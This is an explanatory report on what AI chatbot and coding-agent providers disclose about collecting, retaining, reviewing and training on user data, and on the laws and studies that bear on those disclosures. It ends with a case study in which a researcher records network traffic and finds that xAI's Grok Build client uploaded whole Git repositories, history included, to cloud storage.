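# What AI providers disclose about user data, and what users can check

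## What happens to a prompt after it is sent

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on servers, not on users' phones and laptops, so anything a person types or attaches goes over the internet to the provider, the company that runs the model. Providers describe in privacy policies, settings pages and contracts what they collect, how long they keep it, who may read it and whether they use it to train later models. Users can check a few of these statements and have to take the rest on trust. Théodore Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of five consumer chatbots in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* and found that the protections rest overwhelmingly on promises, which the provider can later revise.

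Coding agents, AI tools that read and edit files and run commands in a software project, increase the amount of data at stake. Anthropic says its agent, Claude Code, can access files in the folder where a user starts it and in any subfolders, access files elsewhere with the user's permission, and run any command the user could run. It can also access the project's recent history in Git, software that keeps a record of earlier versions and deleted files.

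### The path of one request

When a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic's documentation, the client (the program on the developer's machine) adds a great deal of other text before sending it. To measure how much, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents. They started each release in an empty folder, pointed it at their own server instead of the provider's, and submitted the same 21-character prompt. In the latest release of each agent, the prompt made up between 0.02% and 0.07% of the request. Claude Code's request was 74,078 characters long, of which 57,346 were tool definitions, the descriptions of actions that the model can call for.

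Most of that bulk is the vendor's boilerplate and reveals nothing about the user. The revealing part is short: the working folder, the version of the operating system's core, and the date. A folder's path can include a name. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) prints a sample request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the path contains the engineer's user name. The folders in the capture study were empty, so its figures also leave out what a real project adds, such as a file of standing instructions and the notes that Claude Code saved in earlier sessions.

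The request then leaves the machine under TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. TLS hides the text from anyone on the network between client and server, but the provider's server decrypts it because the model needs readable input. The destination can depend on how the user signed in. According to the software company ZenML, Codex sends requests to one address for a ChatGPT login and to another for an OpenAI API key.

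The model runs on the server and produces either a final answer or a tool call. In the example, it first calls a tool to run the project's tests. The client runs the command on the developer's machine and sends the result in a second request, and the cycle continues until the model's output contains no more tool calls. File contents leave the machine during this cycle. In Bolin's sample, the model calls for a command that prints the project's README file, and the next request includes the README's text.

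Each request also repeats everything that came before it. If the client reads a file after the first of twenty requests, it sends that file nineteen times, unless it condenses the conversation along the way. Bolin concedes that the total traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length, but defends this on privacy grounds. If every request is complete in itself, OpenAI's server does not need to store the conversation between requests. This suits customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, apart from stated exceptions.

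*The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay from January 2026, imagines a user who starts Claude Code in a documents folder to build a note-taking app, forgetting that one of the notes there contains a medical record. The record goes to the provider with the other notes, though the user never chose to send it. It may also go to outside services, which many users connect to their agent. OpenAI warns developers that data sent to these services is subject to each service's own retention rules.

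After answering, the provider may write a log. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data for its programming interface. The first is logs for detecting misuse, which may contain prompts and responses and which it keeps for up to 30 days by default. The second is "application state", the data that a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. As part of safety monitoring, automatic filters scan prompts and outputs for misuse, and sometimes a person reads them. All five chatbot companies in the study by Christakis reserve the ability to let staff or contractors see consumer conversations for safety, quality, enforcement or support.

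Months later, the provider may add the stored conversation to a training set, the text it uses to build or improve a model. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the policies of six American AI companies and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. The developer in the example also has a copy, because Claude Code keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's disk for 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

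### Telemetry, and models that run locally

The provider needs prompts, files and command results to answer. Clients also send telemetry, which is data about their own use, such as events, errors and settings. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code reports speed, reliability and usage patterns to Anthropic and sends error reports to Sentry, an outside company that specialises in them. Users can switch both off, but the tool still sends prompts and files whenever they use it. Users therefore can't conclude from "telemetry contains no code" that their code stays on their machine.

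The sequence above describes a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, so users see only its inputs and outputs. Some developers instead publish their models for download. A user with strong enough hardware can run one at home, and the prompt then need not leave the machine. The client and the model are separate pieces of software. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), Codex, a client, works with any server that accepts the same request format. That server can run on the user's own computer.

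When Anthropic writes that Claude Code runs locally, it means that the client and its commands run on the user's machine, while the model still runs on a server. In the web version, the commands also run remotely, and Anthropic copies the whole repository to a virtual machine that it manages. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's host name to Anthropic for a safety check, whichever company serves the model, unless the user turns the check off.

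### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A provider may receive some data, store it, keep it for a given time, let people read it, and train a model on it. These are five separate claims, which arguments about AI and privacy tend to confuse, and each can be true while the next is false. OpenAI's terms for its programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach its models, illustrate this for every pair.

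If a company with Zero Data Retention (ZDR) sends OpenAI a list of customers' addresses through its program, OpenAI does not store the list. A customer with a lesser arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, can run the request in the background and collect the answer later. OpenAI then holds the response on disk for roughly ten minutes before deleting it, unless the program asked for longer storage. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot read unless the law requires a review. Under "Safety Retention", its staff may read whatever its filters flag. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in.

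Any of the five can happen to a prompt without all of the earlier ones. Training requires a stored copy but no human reader, so a provider could truthfully promise that nobody reads a user's chats and still train on all of them. A promise to delete data after 30 days is also hard to verify, because it means that no copy exists on the thirty-first day.

### Why the account matters

The terms that apply to a prompt can depend on the type of account used to send it. Providers offer free personal accounts, paid personal subscriptions, business plans, API access and, for some approved business customers, zero data retention (ZDR). The table gives Anthropic's terms for Claude Code, which Soldani (2026) checked against the company's documentation in November 2026 for *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

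| Account | Does Anthropic train on prompts and code? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Free or paid personal plan, model-improvement setting on | Yes | 5 years |
| Free or paid personal plan, setting off | No, apart from flagged chats and feedback | 30 days |
| Team, Enterprise or API | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days |
| Enterprise with ZDR | Only if the customer opts in | Not after the answer, apart from legal and misuse exceptions |

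The exceptions in the second row come from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, where the company reserves the right to train its safety models on flagged conversations and to use chats that a user has rated with a thumb up or down. Subscribers to any personal plan, including the most expensive, have the same terms as free users. The single setting changes both training and retention, and Christakis objects that this makes the two choices hard to separate.

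Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) set different rules for paid and unpaid requests. Google could use prompts and responses from unpaid requests to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them after Google had disconnected them from the user's account. It promised not to use prompts and responses from paid requests for product improvement. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom got the paid terms even for unpaid requests.

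The tiers exist partly for legal reasons. Under a business contract, the provider usually acts as a data processor, a company that handles data on its customer's behalf, and the customer has its own duties to the people whose data it holds. With a consumer account, the provider decides what the data is for. Providers also have a commercial motive, because real conversations make good training material. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* speculates that cheap coding subscriptions may partly be a way to trade subsidised access for data. Providers give more public-spirited reasons. Anthropic, for example, says the five-year period supports model development and safety improvements.

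The client looks the same on every tier, so people end up on the wrong tier. Anthropic warns that ZDR covers only requests made while signed in to the organisation for which it enabled ZDR. An employee who opens Claude Code on a work laptop with a personal account is not covered by the employer's contract, and if that account has the model-improvement setting on, the employer's code falls under the table's top row.

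### Four positions for checking a claim

Which of the provider's five claims a person can check depends on where they test them from.

The nearest place to check is the user's own machine, where a user can record everything the client sends. The usual tool is an intercepting proxy, a program between the client and the internet that decrypts and logs the traffic. Recorded traffic revealed the uploads by Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. Paixão and colleagues instead redirected each client to their own server. Both methods show what the client transmits, but users get evidence of storage only incidentally, when the provider returns data. If a chat reappears on a second device, the provider must have stored it, but a chat's disappearance from the screen does not show whether the provider deleted it.

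Outside testing examines the model instead of the traffic. A researcher sends prompts to a hosted model and checks the outputs for signs that it learned a particular text. That text may be a canary, a unique string the tester planted in advance. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes one such method, which needs only a few queries and the model's visible outputs, and treats the results as evidence about training, not proof. Outside testing directly addresses only claims about training. A positive result would also imply that the provider had received and stored the text, but it wouldn't show whether anyone read it or how long the provider kept the original.

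Inspectors inside the company could in principle check all five. How much they learn depends on the access the company grants, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts into levels. "Black-box" access means querying the model, as an outside tester can. "White-box" access opens up the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and its internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access, which includes logs, source code and training data, is more useful for questions about user data because storage, deletion and human reading leave traces in the company's systems rather than in the model. A narrower form of inspection already exists in the SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines whether a company's security and privacy controls match the company's own description of them. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* names SOC 2 among other standards.

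A regulator can check the same five claims without the company's consent, since it can legally demand documents and answers and punish false ones. In the United States, this falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission, which can hold businesses to their published privacy notices. King and colleagues count three cases in which the commission made companies delete both personal data they had used to train AI systems and the algorithms built from it. When they wrote in 2025, the commission had brought no privacy case against a developer of large language models.

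## What providers disclose and what the law requires

A regulator can punish a company for a false statement only if the statement is precise enough to be false. Providers and their critics both say they want transparency, but the word covers anything from a 6,000-word privacy policy to a one-line warning beside the text box. To judge what providers publish, readers need a narrower standard, so that they can clearly tell whether a document meets it.

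### Five tests of a disclosure

A disclosure is findable if a user can reach it from the main privacy policy, or from the screen where they type, without hunting through other pages. It is specific if it names the data, the purpose, the retention period and the recipients. It is accurate if it matches what the company does. It is current if it describes the product as it works today and the company tells users about changes. Any control that comes with it must also work, so that turning off training stops the company from training on the user's data.

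To learn how OpenAI handles ChatGPT conversations, King and colleagues had to read its main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages. For nearly every company they studied, secondary pages described practices that the main policy left out. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages. King and colleagues want the main policy to include everything on the other pages, which would let users find it in one place.

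Meta says it keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", to meet legal obligations, or to protect its own and others' interests. Nobody outside Meta could show that the company had broken this policy. Anthropic gives specific retention periods of 30 days and five years.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) examines five chatbot companies, all of which promise in some form not to sell users' data. A company that keeps this promise will still pass chat data to cloud hosts, analytics firms, contractors who review conversations and customer-support systems. Contracts usually bind these vendors, and Christakis regards the promises as genuine, but he objects that users cannot find out who may see their conversations, under what constraints and for how long.

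Disclosures also go out of date quickly. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy dating from February 2021 to June 2025, roughly one every eleven weeks. Some revisions reverse earlier statements. Until December 2023, the French provider Mistral stated that it did not collect private or customer data. That month it launched a product and replaced the statement with a description of what it collects.

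Readers can tell from the documents alone how easy a disclosure is to find and how specific it is, but not whether it is accurate. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies that host models, had labelled some of those companies' endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) as offering zero data retention. According to TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts*, OpenRouter dropped three hosts and took 125 endpoints off the zero-retention list after security research in which Dragos planted secret strings in about two million prompts and found them in use.

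A privacy control can fail even when the provider's disclosures are accurate. At at least two of the companies in Christakis's study, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's training opt-out for the whole conversation, without a warning. He learned this from material the companies publish, but a user who relied on the opt-out switch alone would not know it.

### The legal duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018. When a company collects personal data from someone, it must tell them its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will store it. It must do this concisely, in plain language and in an easily accessible form. These disclosures can still be vague, because a company may list categories of recipients instead of names, and if it cannot give a storage period it may give the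 criteria for setting one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who request access to their data have the right to learn the actual recipients, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is excessive.

A notice under the GDPR does not mean that the user has consented. In the policies King and colleagues read, every company that cited the GDPR gave "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. This basis does not require consent, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh the company's reason for using the data.

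The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) allows companies to collect personal data but requires them to post a privacy policy. The policy must list the categories of personal information the company collected in the previous twelve months, the sources, the business purposes and the third parties that received the information. The company must update it at least once a year. When it collects data, the company must also state how long it intends to keep each category, or how it will decide. The CCPA's regulations say the policy's purpose is to give a "comprehensive description" of the company's practices, and King and colleagues used that phrase as their standard. They doubt that a company complies if it puts important facts about chat data only in secondary pages.

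California also acts against controls that fail. TrustList's *California fines Hertz $1.55m and orders quarterly tests of its tags* reports that the state's privacy agency fined the car-rental company in a case about opt-out signals, which browsers send to tell websites not to sell or share a visitor's data. The agency also ordered quarterly tests, which is the closest any of these laws has come to enforcing the criterion that a switch must work.

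The EU's AI Act is one of two newer laws that deal with training data. It requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the European Commission's AI Office published the form for these summaries on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". Providers list their sources under five headings, which are public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the internet, user data and synthetic data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Under user data, a provider states whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its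 other services.

A completed summary therefore records, under threat of a fine, whether the provider trained a given model on chats. It describes the model as a whole, so users cannot learn from it whether their own conversations were included. It also does not cover how long providers keep chats or whether people read them. The Commission designed the form mainly for copyright holders.

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand technical documents, and it has opened a tool through which anyone can report a suspected violation (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for certain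 high-risk systems until December 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*), but the summaries are still due. Providers have until August 2027 to publish them for models that were on the market before August 2025.

There is little early evidence of the Act's influence. Of the eleven providers that Tao and colleagues followed, only Mistral had mentioned it in a privacy document, a set of extra terms on who is responsible for what. Their collection ends in August 2025, the month the duty began, so this shows at most that providers had not prepared for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that foundation models, the large general models that chatbots run on, became less transparent during 2025 after improving the year before.

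California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains personal information, and the period in which they collected it. The list has no item specifically for users' conversations. Almost any developer that trained on web pages would have to answer yes on personal information, because those pages are full of names and biographies, so a reader could not learn from that answer whether the developer also trained on chats. King and colleagues, writing before the law took effect, expected little from it because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

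The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to explain how they use personal data. The main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that promises to delete chats after 30 days and keeps them for 60 has probably broken this rule. A promise to keep chats for as long as the company needs them is much harder to break. The rule therefore protects users from false disclosures but also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. European and Californian law require companies to state how long they keep data, but this only partly solves the problem, because companies may give the criteria they use to decide instead of a specific period.

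Users who want to enforce a provider's promises themselves may have to travel to do so. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of five providers and notes that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's send them to Hangzhou.

### What researchers found in the documents

King and colleagues studied the privacy documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected what the sign-up screens and settings pointed to, for a total of 28 documents. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories mainly from the CCPA, with some from the GDPR and some of their own for training data. A second team member reviewed each person's labels.

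| Company | Does it train on chats by default? | Can users opt out? | Does it keep chats indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table gives King and colleagues' summary of the policies, with Anthropic's entry adjusted for the change it announced in August 2025. All six companies appear to train on chats, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep users' interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". More generally, they read "may" as "does" unless a company explicitly rules a practice out. This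 is a sensible precaution for users, but companies may seldom use some of the rights they reserve.

The study's text and summary table are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, neither Google nor Meta offers a clear way to opt out of training, but the table lists one for Google. In the text, all six companies keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks, but the table lists three. Some of these differences may come from how terms were defined. They also suggest that the companies' documents leave much unclear, since trained readers had checked one another's work.

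Of the six providers, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. None explained how it stores chats before training, or whether and when it separates them from the user's identity. Four appeared to include teenagers' conversations in their training data. Meta and Microsoft disclosed that they may also train on data from their other products, such as public posts or searches, so someone who reads only the chatbot's policy would not learn about all the data they may use.

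Christakis covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Between 1 and 23 February 2026 he collected policies, terms, help pages, company announcements and screenshots of warnings and settings, excluding business accounts and programming interfaces. He agrees with King and colleagues on training by default, nine months later and with two more companies. His screenshots also show that, of the five, only Gemini tells users prominently in the chat interface that people may read their conversations.

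The screenshots and announcements also show how quickly descriptions of providers' practices can become outdated. Tao and colleagues, whose collection ends in August 2025, observed that providers' policies played down advertising. Christakis reports that by February 2026 OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Personalised advertising was on by default and drew on past chats if the user had the memory feature switched on.

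Tao and colleagues gathered 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries. They compared successive versions sentence by sentence and found 3,463 edits. For Google and Meta they used only the AI-specific supplements, because the main policies cover so much else. The policies averaged 3,346 words, 54% more than the 2,178-word average for general software in 2019. But ChatGPT and its rivals are better compared with popular software, and AI policies are only about 5% longer than the policies of popular software in 2018, which a separate count put at about 3,200 words.

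The evidence that policies are hard to read is stronger. The median policy had a reading level of 15.7 years of American schooling in 2025, well into a university degree, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. That was up from 14.8 in 2023, and the median for general software was 13.2 in 2019. Tao and colleagues also found that the share of sentences containing at least one word from a list of hedges, such as "might" and "sometimes", fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. That is still slightly above the 72% that an earlier study found for general software in 2021. The count is crude because a hedge can be accurate, as in "we may read flagged chats" when staff read only some of them.

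Their examples of individual edits show in more detail how vagueness spreads. OpenAI retitled its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to the CCPA with "local law". Mistral wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then later changed this to "good practices". In the European version of its policy, OpenAI deleted "may" from a sentence about aggregating data and then put it back. xAI and Alibaba appear to have adapted a clause on user feedback from Anthropic's policy. Borrowed text can be accurate, but it may describe the competitor's product instead of the company's own.

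Companies mostly revised their policies when they launched products. They responded to regulators more slowly, and usually only when a regulator had acted against them specifically. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and of model training one month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's data protection authority went to court over Grok. Tao and colleagues do not treat this timing as proof of cause, but the pattern suggests that a case against a company changes its policy more than general legislation does.

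The largest sample comes from the news site Cybernews, which ranked 500 AI companies from 36 countries on privacy, security, organisational transparency and public perception. Its researchers read every company's policy to score privacy. Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* reports that 42% of the companies did not address training on user data and another 21% addressed it vaguely. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* reports that 9% did not say how long they keep user data and 56% were vague about it. In total, 315 companies were silent or vague about training and 325 about retention.

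Most of these companies do not make well-known chatbots. The ranking covers music generators, design tools and writing assistants, and many of their makers probably use another company's model and train none of their own. If so, their silence about training may be harmless. The GDPR requires a company that trains on personal data to disclose that purpose, so a silent company either does no such training or is breaking the law, and the reader cannot tell which. Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* reports that larger companies had clearer policies than smaller ones, so the studies of five or six very large companies probably describe policies that are clearer than most.

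Cybernews concedes that its method cannot verify what companies do, and the same is true of every study of policy texts. Christakis does not claim to audit companies' systems, and treats an ambiguous document as a finding in itself. Rankings can obscure this limit by reducing policies to a score. Incogni, which sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, gives 13 AI platforms risk points on 11 criteria in its *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026). The safest platform, Vibe, received just under 4 of a possible 9 points on what happens to a message after a user sends it. A company could improve such a score by rewriting its policy without changing how it handles data, and a company with good practices would rank low if its policy were poorly written.

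### The providers' case

Providers publish a good deal about privacy. Tao and colleagues counted 24 Anthropic help articles that touched on the subject, in addition to the company's privacy policy. King and colleagues found that some secondary pages were clearer than the main policies and a click away from the chat window. On its Gemini page, Google asks users, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations". Anthropic says it trains its models to "not disclose or repeat personal data" that they picked up by accident in training.

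Providers also defend training on conversations as a benefit to users. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone" and says that sharing improves ChatGPT for the person who shares as well as for others. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its Copilot chatbot serve regional languages and cultures. King and colleagues call OpenAI's wording guilt-shaming, because a user who declines seems to be letting everyone else down. The benefit may well be real, but the label leaves out the reasons to refuse, which users also need to make a choice.

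Companies can get stricter privacy terms. OpenAI states that "organizations are opted out of data-sharing by default". King and colleagues argue that this creates two tiers, because paying organisations get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for, if they can get it at all.

Tao and colleagues suggest three reasons for vague wording other than bad faith. The behaviour of AI models is hard to describe exactly. Laws differ from country to country, so general phrases let one policy serve everywhere. Products also change so fast that a concrete statement may be false within months. The last is a serious concern in the United States, where a company that forgets to update a precise promise risks a charge of deception.

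These reasons explain some of the hedging, but not why it appears mostly in consumer documents. OpenAI's terms for its programming interface give periods in days and even minutes, although the company deals with the same unpredictable models and patchwork of laws in both markets. The difference is that business customers can refuse to sign.

### Would anyone read a better disclosure?

Providers could also reply that people ignore privacy policies, so more detail would only produce longer documents that nobody reads. The evidence that people ignore them is strong. King and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers would need hundreds of hours to read the policies they encounter. Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read, according to Cawley (2026). Even users who care often do nothing. In a survey of 211 chatbot users cited by Tao and colleagues, only 7% had opted out of training.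 In a British study cited by Christakis, 76% of users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

More detailed disclosures have had disappointing results elsewhere too. Tao and colleagues cite research on privacy labels for iPhone apps, in which richer labels made people more worried and less willing to install an app but did not help them understand what it did. They also cite work which found that users do not seem to go beyond the first layer of a layered notice.

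Privacy policies can be more specific without being longer. "30 days" is more specific and shorter than Meta's sentence about keeping information as long as it needs to. Much of the policies' length comes from hedges, regional sections and repeated definitions, and a company could cut much of this while adding the few numbers that matter. King and colleagues reject longer disclosures as a solution and ask for standardised ones.

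Surveys suggest that people want to know only a few facts. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, which Christakis cites, 45% thought that chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. A screen that told users whether the company stores, reads, trains on or advertises with their chats would address both concerns in a few lines. Christakis proposes showing notices of this kind when they matter: a standard warning in the chat window that people may read conversations, a message when a chat moves to another service, and, where feasible, an alert when a reviewer opens a chat.

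Few readers of the full policies are ordinary users. King and colleagues, Christakis, and Tao and colleagues all worked from the full texts, as do regulators, journalists and corporate buyers. Their findings reach people who never open a policy, and a regulator who alleges deception needs an exact sentence to cite. A short notice and a complete document therefore serve different purposes, and a provider can publish both. Providers already publish their documents in layers, but King and colleagues found that facts in the lower layers are missing from the main policy, where a reader would expect to find them.

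AI may also change who reads policy documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have added tools that answer questions about their policies, which helps users find clauses deep in the help pages. These tools cannot find a retention period that the company never wrote down, and their answers may confuse users. When Christakis asked the five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas in a consumer chat would leak to other users, each first called the risk very or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as disguising the idea or using a model on the user's own computer.

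## How the Grok Build uploads were found by recording traffic

The pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found that it was copying whole repositories to xAI's cloud storage, including files it had never opened (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and also publishes as SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. Other people can repeat the work with a computer and free software, because cereblab published the commands and many of the captured files, along with an account of one conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

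### What xAI had published

xAI launched Grok Build as an early beta for subscribers to two paid consumer plans. The launch post, xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, covers planning, parallel agents and plug-ins, and has nothing on where a user's code goes.

The documentation for enterprise customers was more informative. Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes to xAI's products, has a copy from 28 June, two weeks before the case became public (*pages/build/enterprise.md*, 2026). It divides a session into six phases. The first five follow an ordinary request from the user's prompt to the model's response. The last is the end of the session, after which xAI said it kept no prompts, code or responses "at the inference layer" for ZDR customers. None of the six phases includes a copy of the repository. xAI also listed the internet addresses that the client contacts, and described Google's cloud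 storage only as a backup source for downloading the program.

xAI described the traffic that the model needs but left out a much larger upload. cereblab also found no mention of the upload in the installation script or the quick-start guide, though the search did not cover everything xAI had published. Some press reports also accused xAI of making a false claim, which is less well supported. According to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool with the words "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". TNW linked to no xAI page for this, and the sentence is in neither the launch post nor the June documentation. It would also contradict the documentation, which describes the client sending file contents to the server.

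### Setting up the recording

cereblab first identified exactly which program was under test. The installed copy was version 0.2.93, and cereblab published its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any part of the file does. Anyone repeating the test can compare hashes and know that they have the same program. A user called wetlink did this on a second Mac and posted the matching hash in the comments under the analysis.

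The next part of the setup is the intercepting proxy, in this case the free program mitmproxy. A client would normally refuse to connect to it, because a server must present a certificate when a client opens a TLS connection. The certificate is a file that confirms the server's identity and is signed by an authority on the computer's trusted list. When mitmproxy first runs, it creates its own authority, which the tester adds to that list. The proxy can then present a trusted certificate for any address the client requests, decrypt and record what the client sends, and encrypt it again before passing it to the real server. The server responds as usual, and the client works normally.

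This fails if the client accepts only a certificate built into it, a precaution called certificate pinning. Grok Build accepted mitmproxy's certificate. xAI's June documentation explains how to add an inspecting proxy's certificate, because companies often examine traffic on their own networks this way.

The tester then starts the client with a setting that routes its connections through the proxy. According to xAI's documentation, Grok Build uses the standard setting. A program that didn't use it could send data that never reached the log. A recorded upload is still strong evidence that data was sent, but how much an empty log proves depends on the tester's reasons for thinking that all the traffic passed through the proxy.

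cereblab ran the first tests on a throwaway repository full of canaries. Each file contained a unique marker, so any marker in the captured traffic would identify the file it came from. One file imitated a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. It held an invented API key and an invented database password, both containing the string CANARY7F3A9. Because the secrets were fake, cereblab could let them leak and publish the evidence.

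A small script logged each request's address, size in bytes and status code, the number a server returns to report what it did with the request. A status of 200 means the server received and accepted the request, 402 means payment is due, and 429 means the user has sent too many requests. The script also saved the full contents of requests to xAI's servers. The address shows where data went, and the size shows how much was sent, even when the tester can't read the contents.

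Coding agents normally send files as they work, so finding source code in the traffic is not unusual. cereblab therefore also ran Grok Build with a control prompt, "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." The agent has no reason to send a file's contents in response to that prompt, so if a file leaves the machine anyway, the client sent it for some purpose other than answering.

### What left the machine

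Grok Build used two channels, which cereblab could tell apart by their addresses. The model channel carried prompts, file contents and command results to the model. When the agent read the secrets file, the client sent its text over this channel word for word, with the fake key and password unredacted, in a request of 48,070 bytes. The client also put the text in an archive of the session and uploaded the archive through a separate storage channel, where xAI's server accepted it.

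Cereblab's early control prompt covered only the model channel. A search of the captured requests did not find the marker from the unread file, which at first suggested that Grok Build sent nothing else. But the storage uploads were compressed, so a text search could not have found the marker in them.

To get around this, cereblab measured sizes instead. The test repository held about 12 GB of random data, which can't be compressed, so any copy of it would be about as large as the original. This is what the proxy logged in one session:

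| | Model channel | Storage channel |
|---|---|---|
| Total sent | 196,705 bytes (192 KB) | 5,476,228,005 bytes (5.10 GiB) |
| Number of requests | 5 | 83 |
| Largest request | 60,394 bytes | About 75 MB |
| Requests that failed | 4, over usage limits | None |

The storage channel carried about 27,800 times as much data as the model channel. The model can't have read the repository, because the model channel's 192 KB can't hold gigabytes of random data, yet the data left the machine. Most of the storage requests succeeded after xAI's server had begun refusing model requests because the account had used up its free quota, so the upload didn't depend on the model answering.

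The ratio of 27,800, which many news reports led with, depends on the size of the repository that cereblab chose. With a small project, the two channels would have carried similar amounts. The total is also a minimum, since cereblab stopped recording while data was still going out. More generally, the storage channel carried more data for larger repositories. cereblab saw the same pattern at about 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB, but kept the log only for the 12 GB run.

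Byte counts don't show which files were uploaded, so cereblab paid for a higher usage limit and ran the control prompt on a real project, with a new canary in a file that the agent had no reason to open. This time the client sent the repository as a Git bundle, a single file that packs a project together with its history. The bundle was only 152,102 bytes, and xAI's server accepted it. Git can open a bundle like an ordinary repository, so cereblab saved the captured request and cloned the bundle. The clone contained 47 files and a history of four commits, or saved versions. It included the unread file with its canary intact. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated project.

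The upload was more serious for developers because it included the history, which keeps any password that someone committed by mistake and later deleted. The Hacker News, a security news site, advised users to replace any credential that Grok Build might have sent, including those deleted from the project long ago.

cereblab had turned off "Improve the model", xAI's consumer setting for training, before the bundle test. The upload happened regardless. The proxy had also recorded the settings that the client downloads from xAI's server, and these still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The training switch did not control the upload.

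The data was going to a Google storage area called `grok-code-session-traces`. The program's code names this storage area, and a file that the client had prepared for upload gave each project file a destination there. Most of the traffic reached it through the same server name that the model channel uses, which xAI's documentation lists as required. A company firewall that filters by server name could not have blocked this traffic without also blocking the model.

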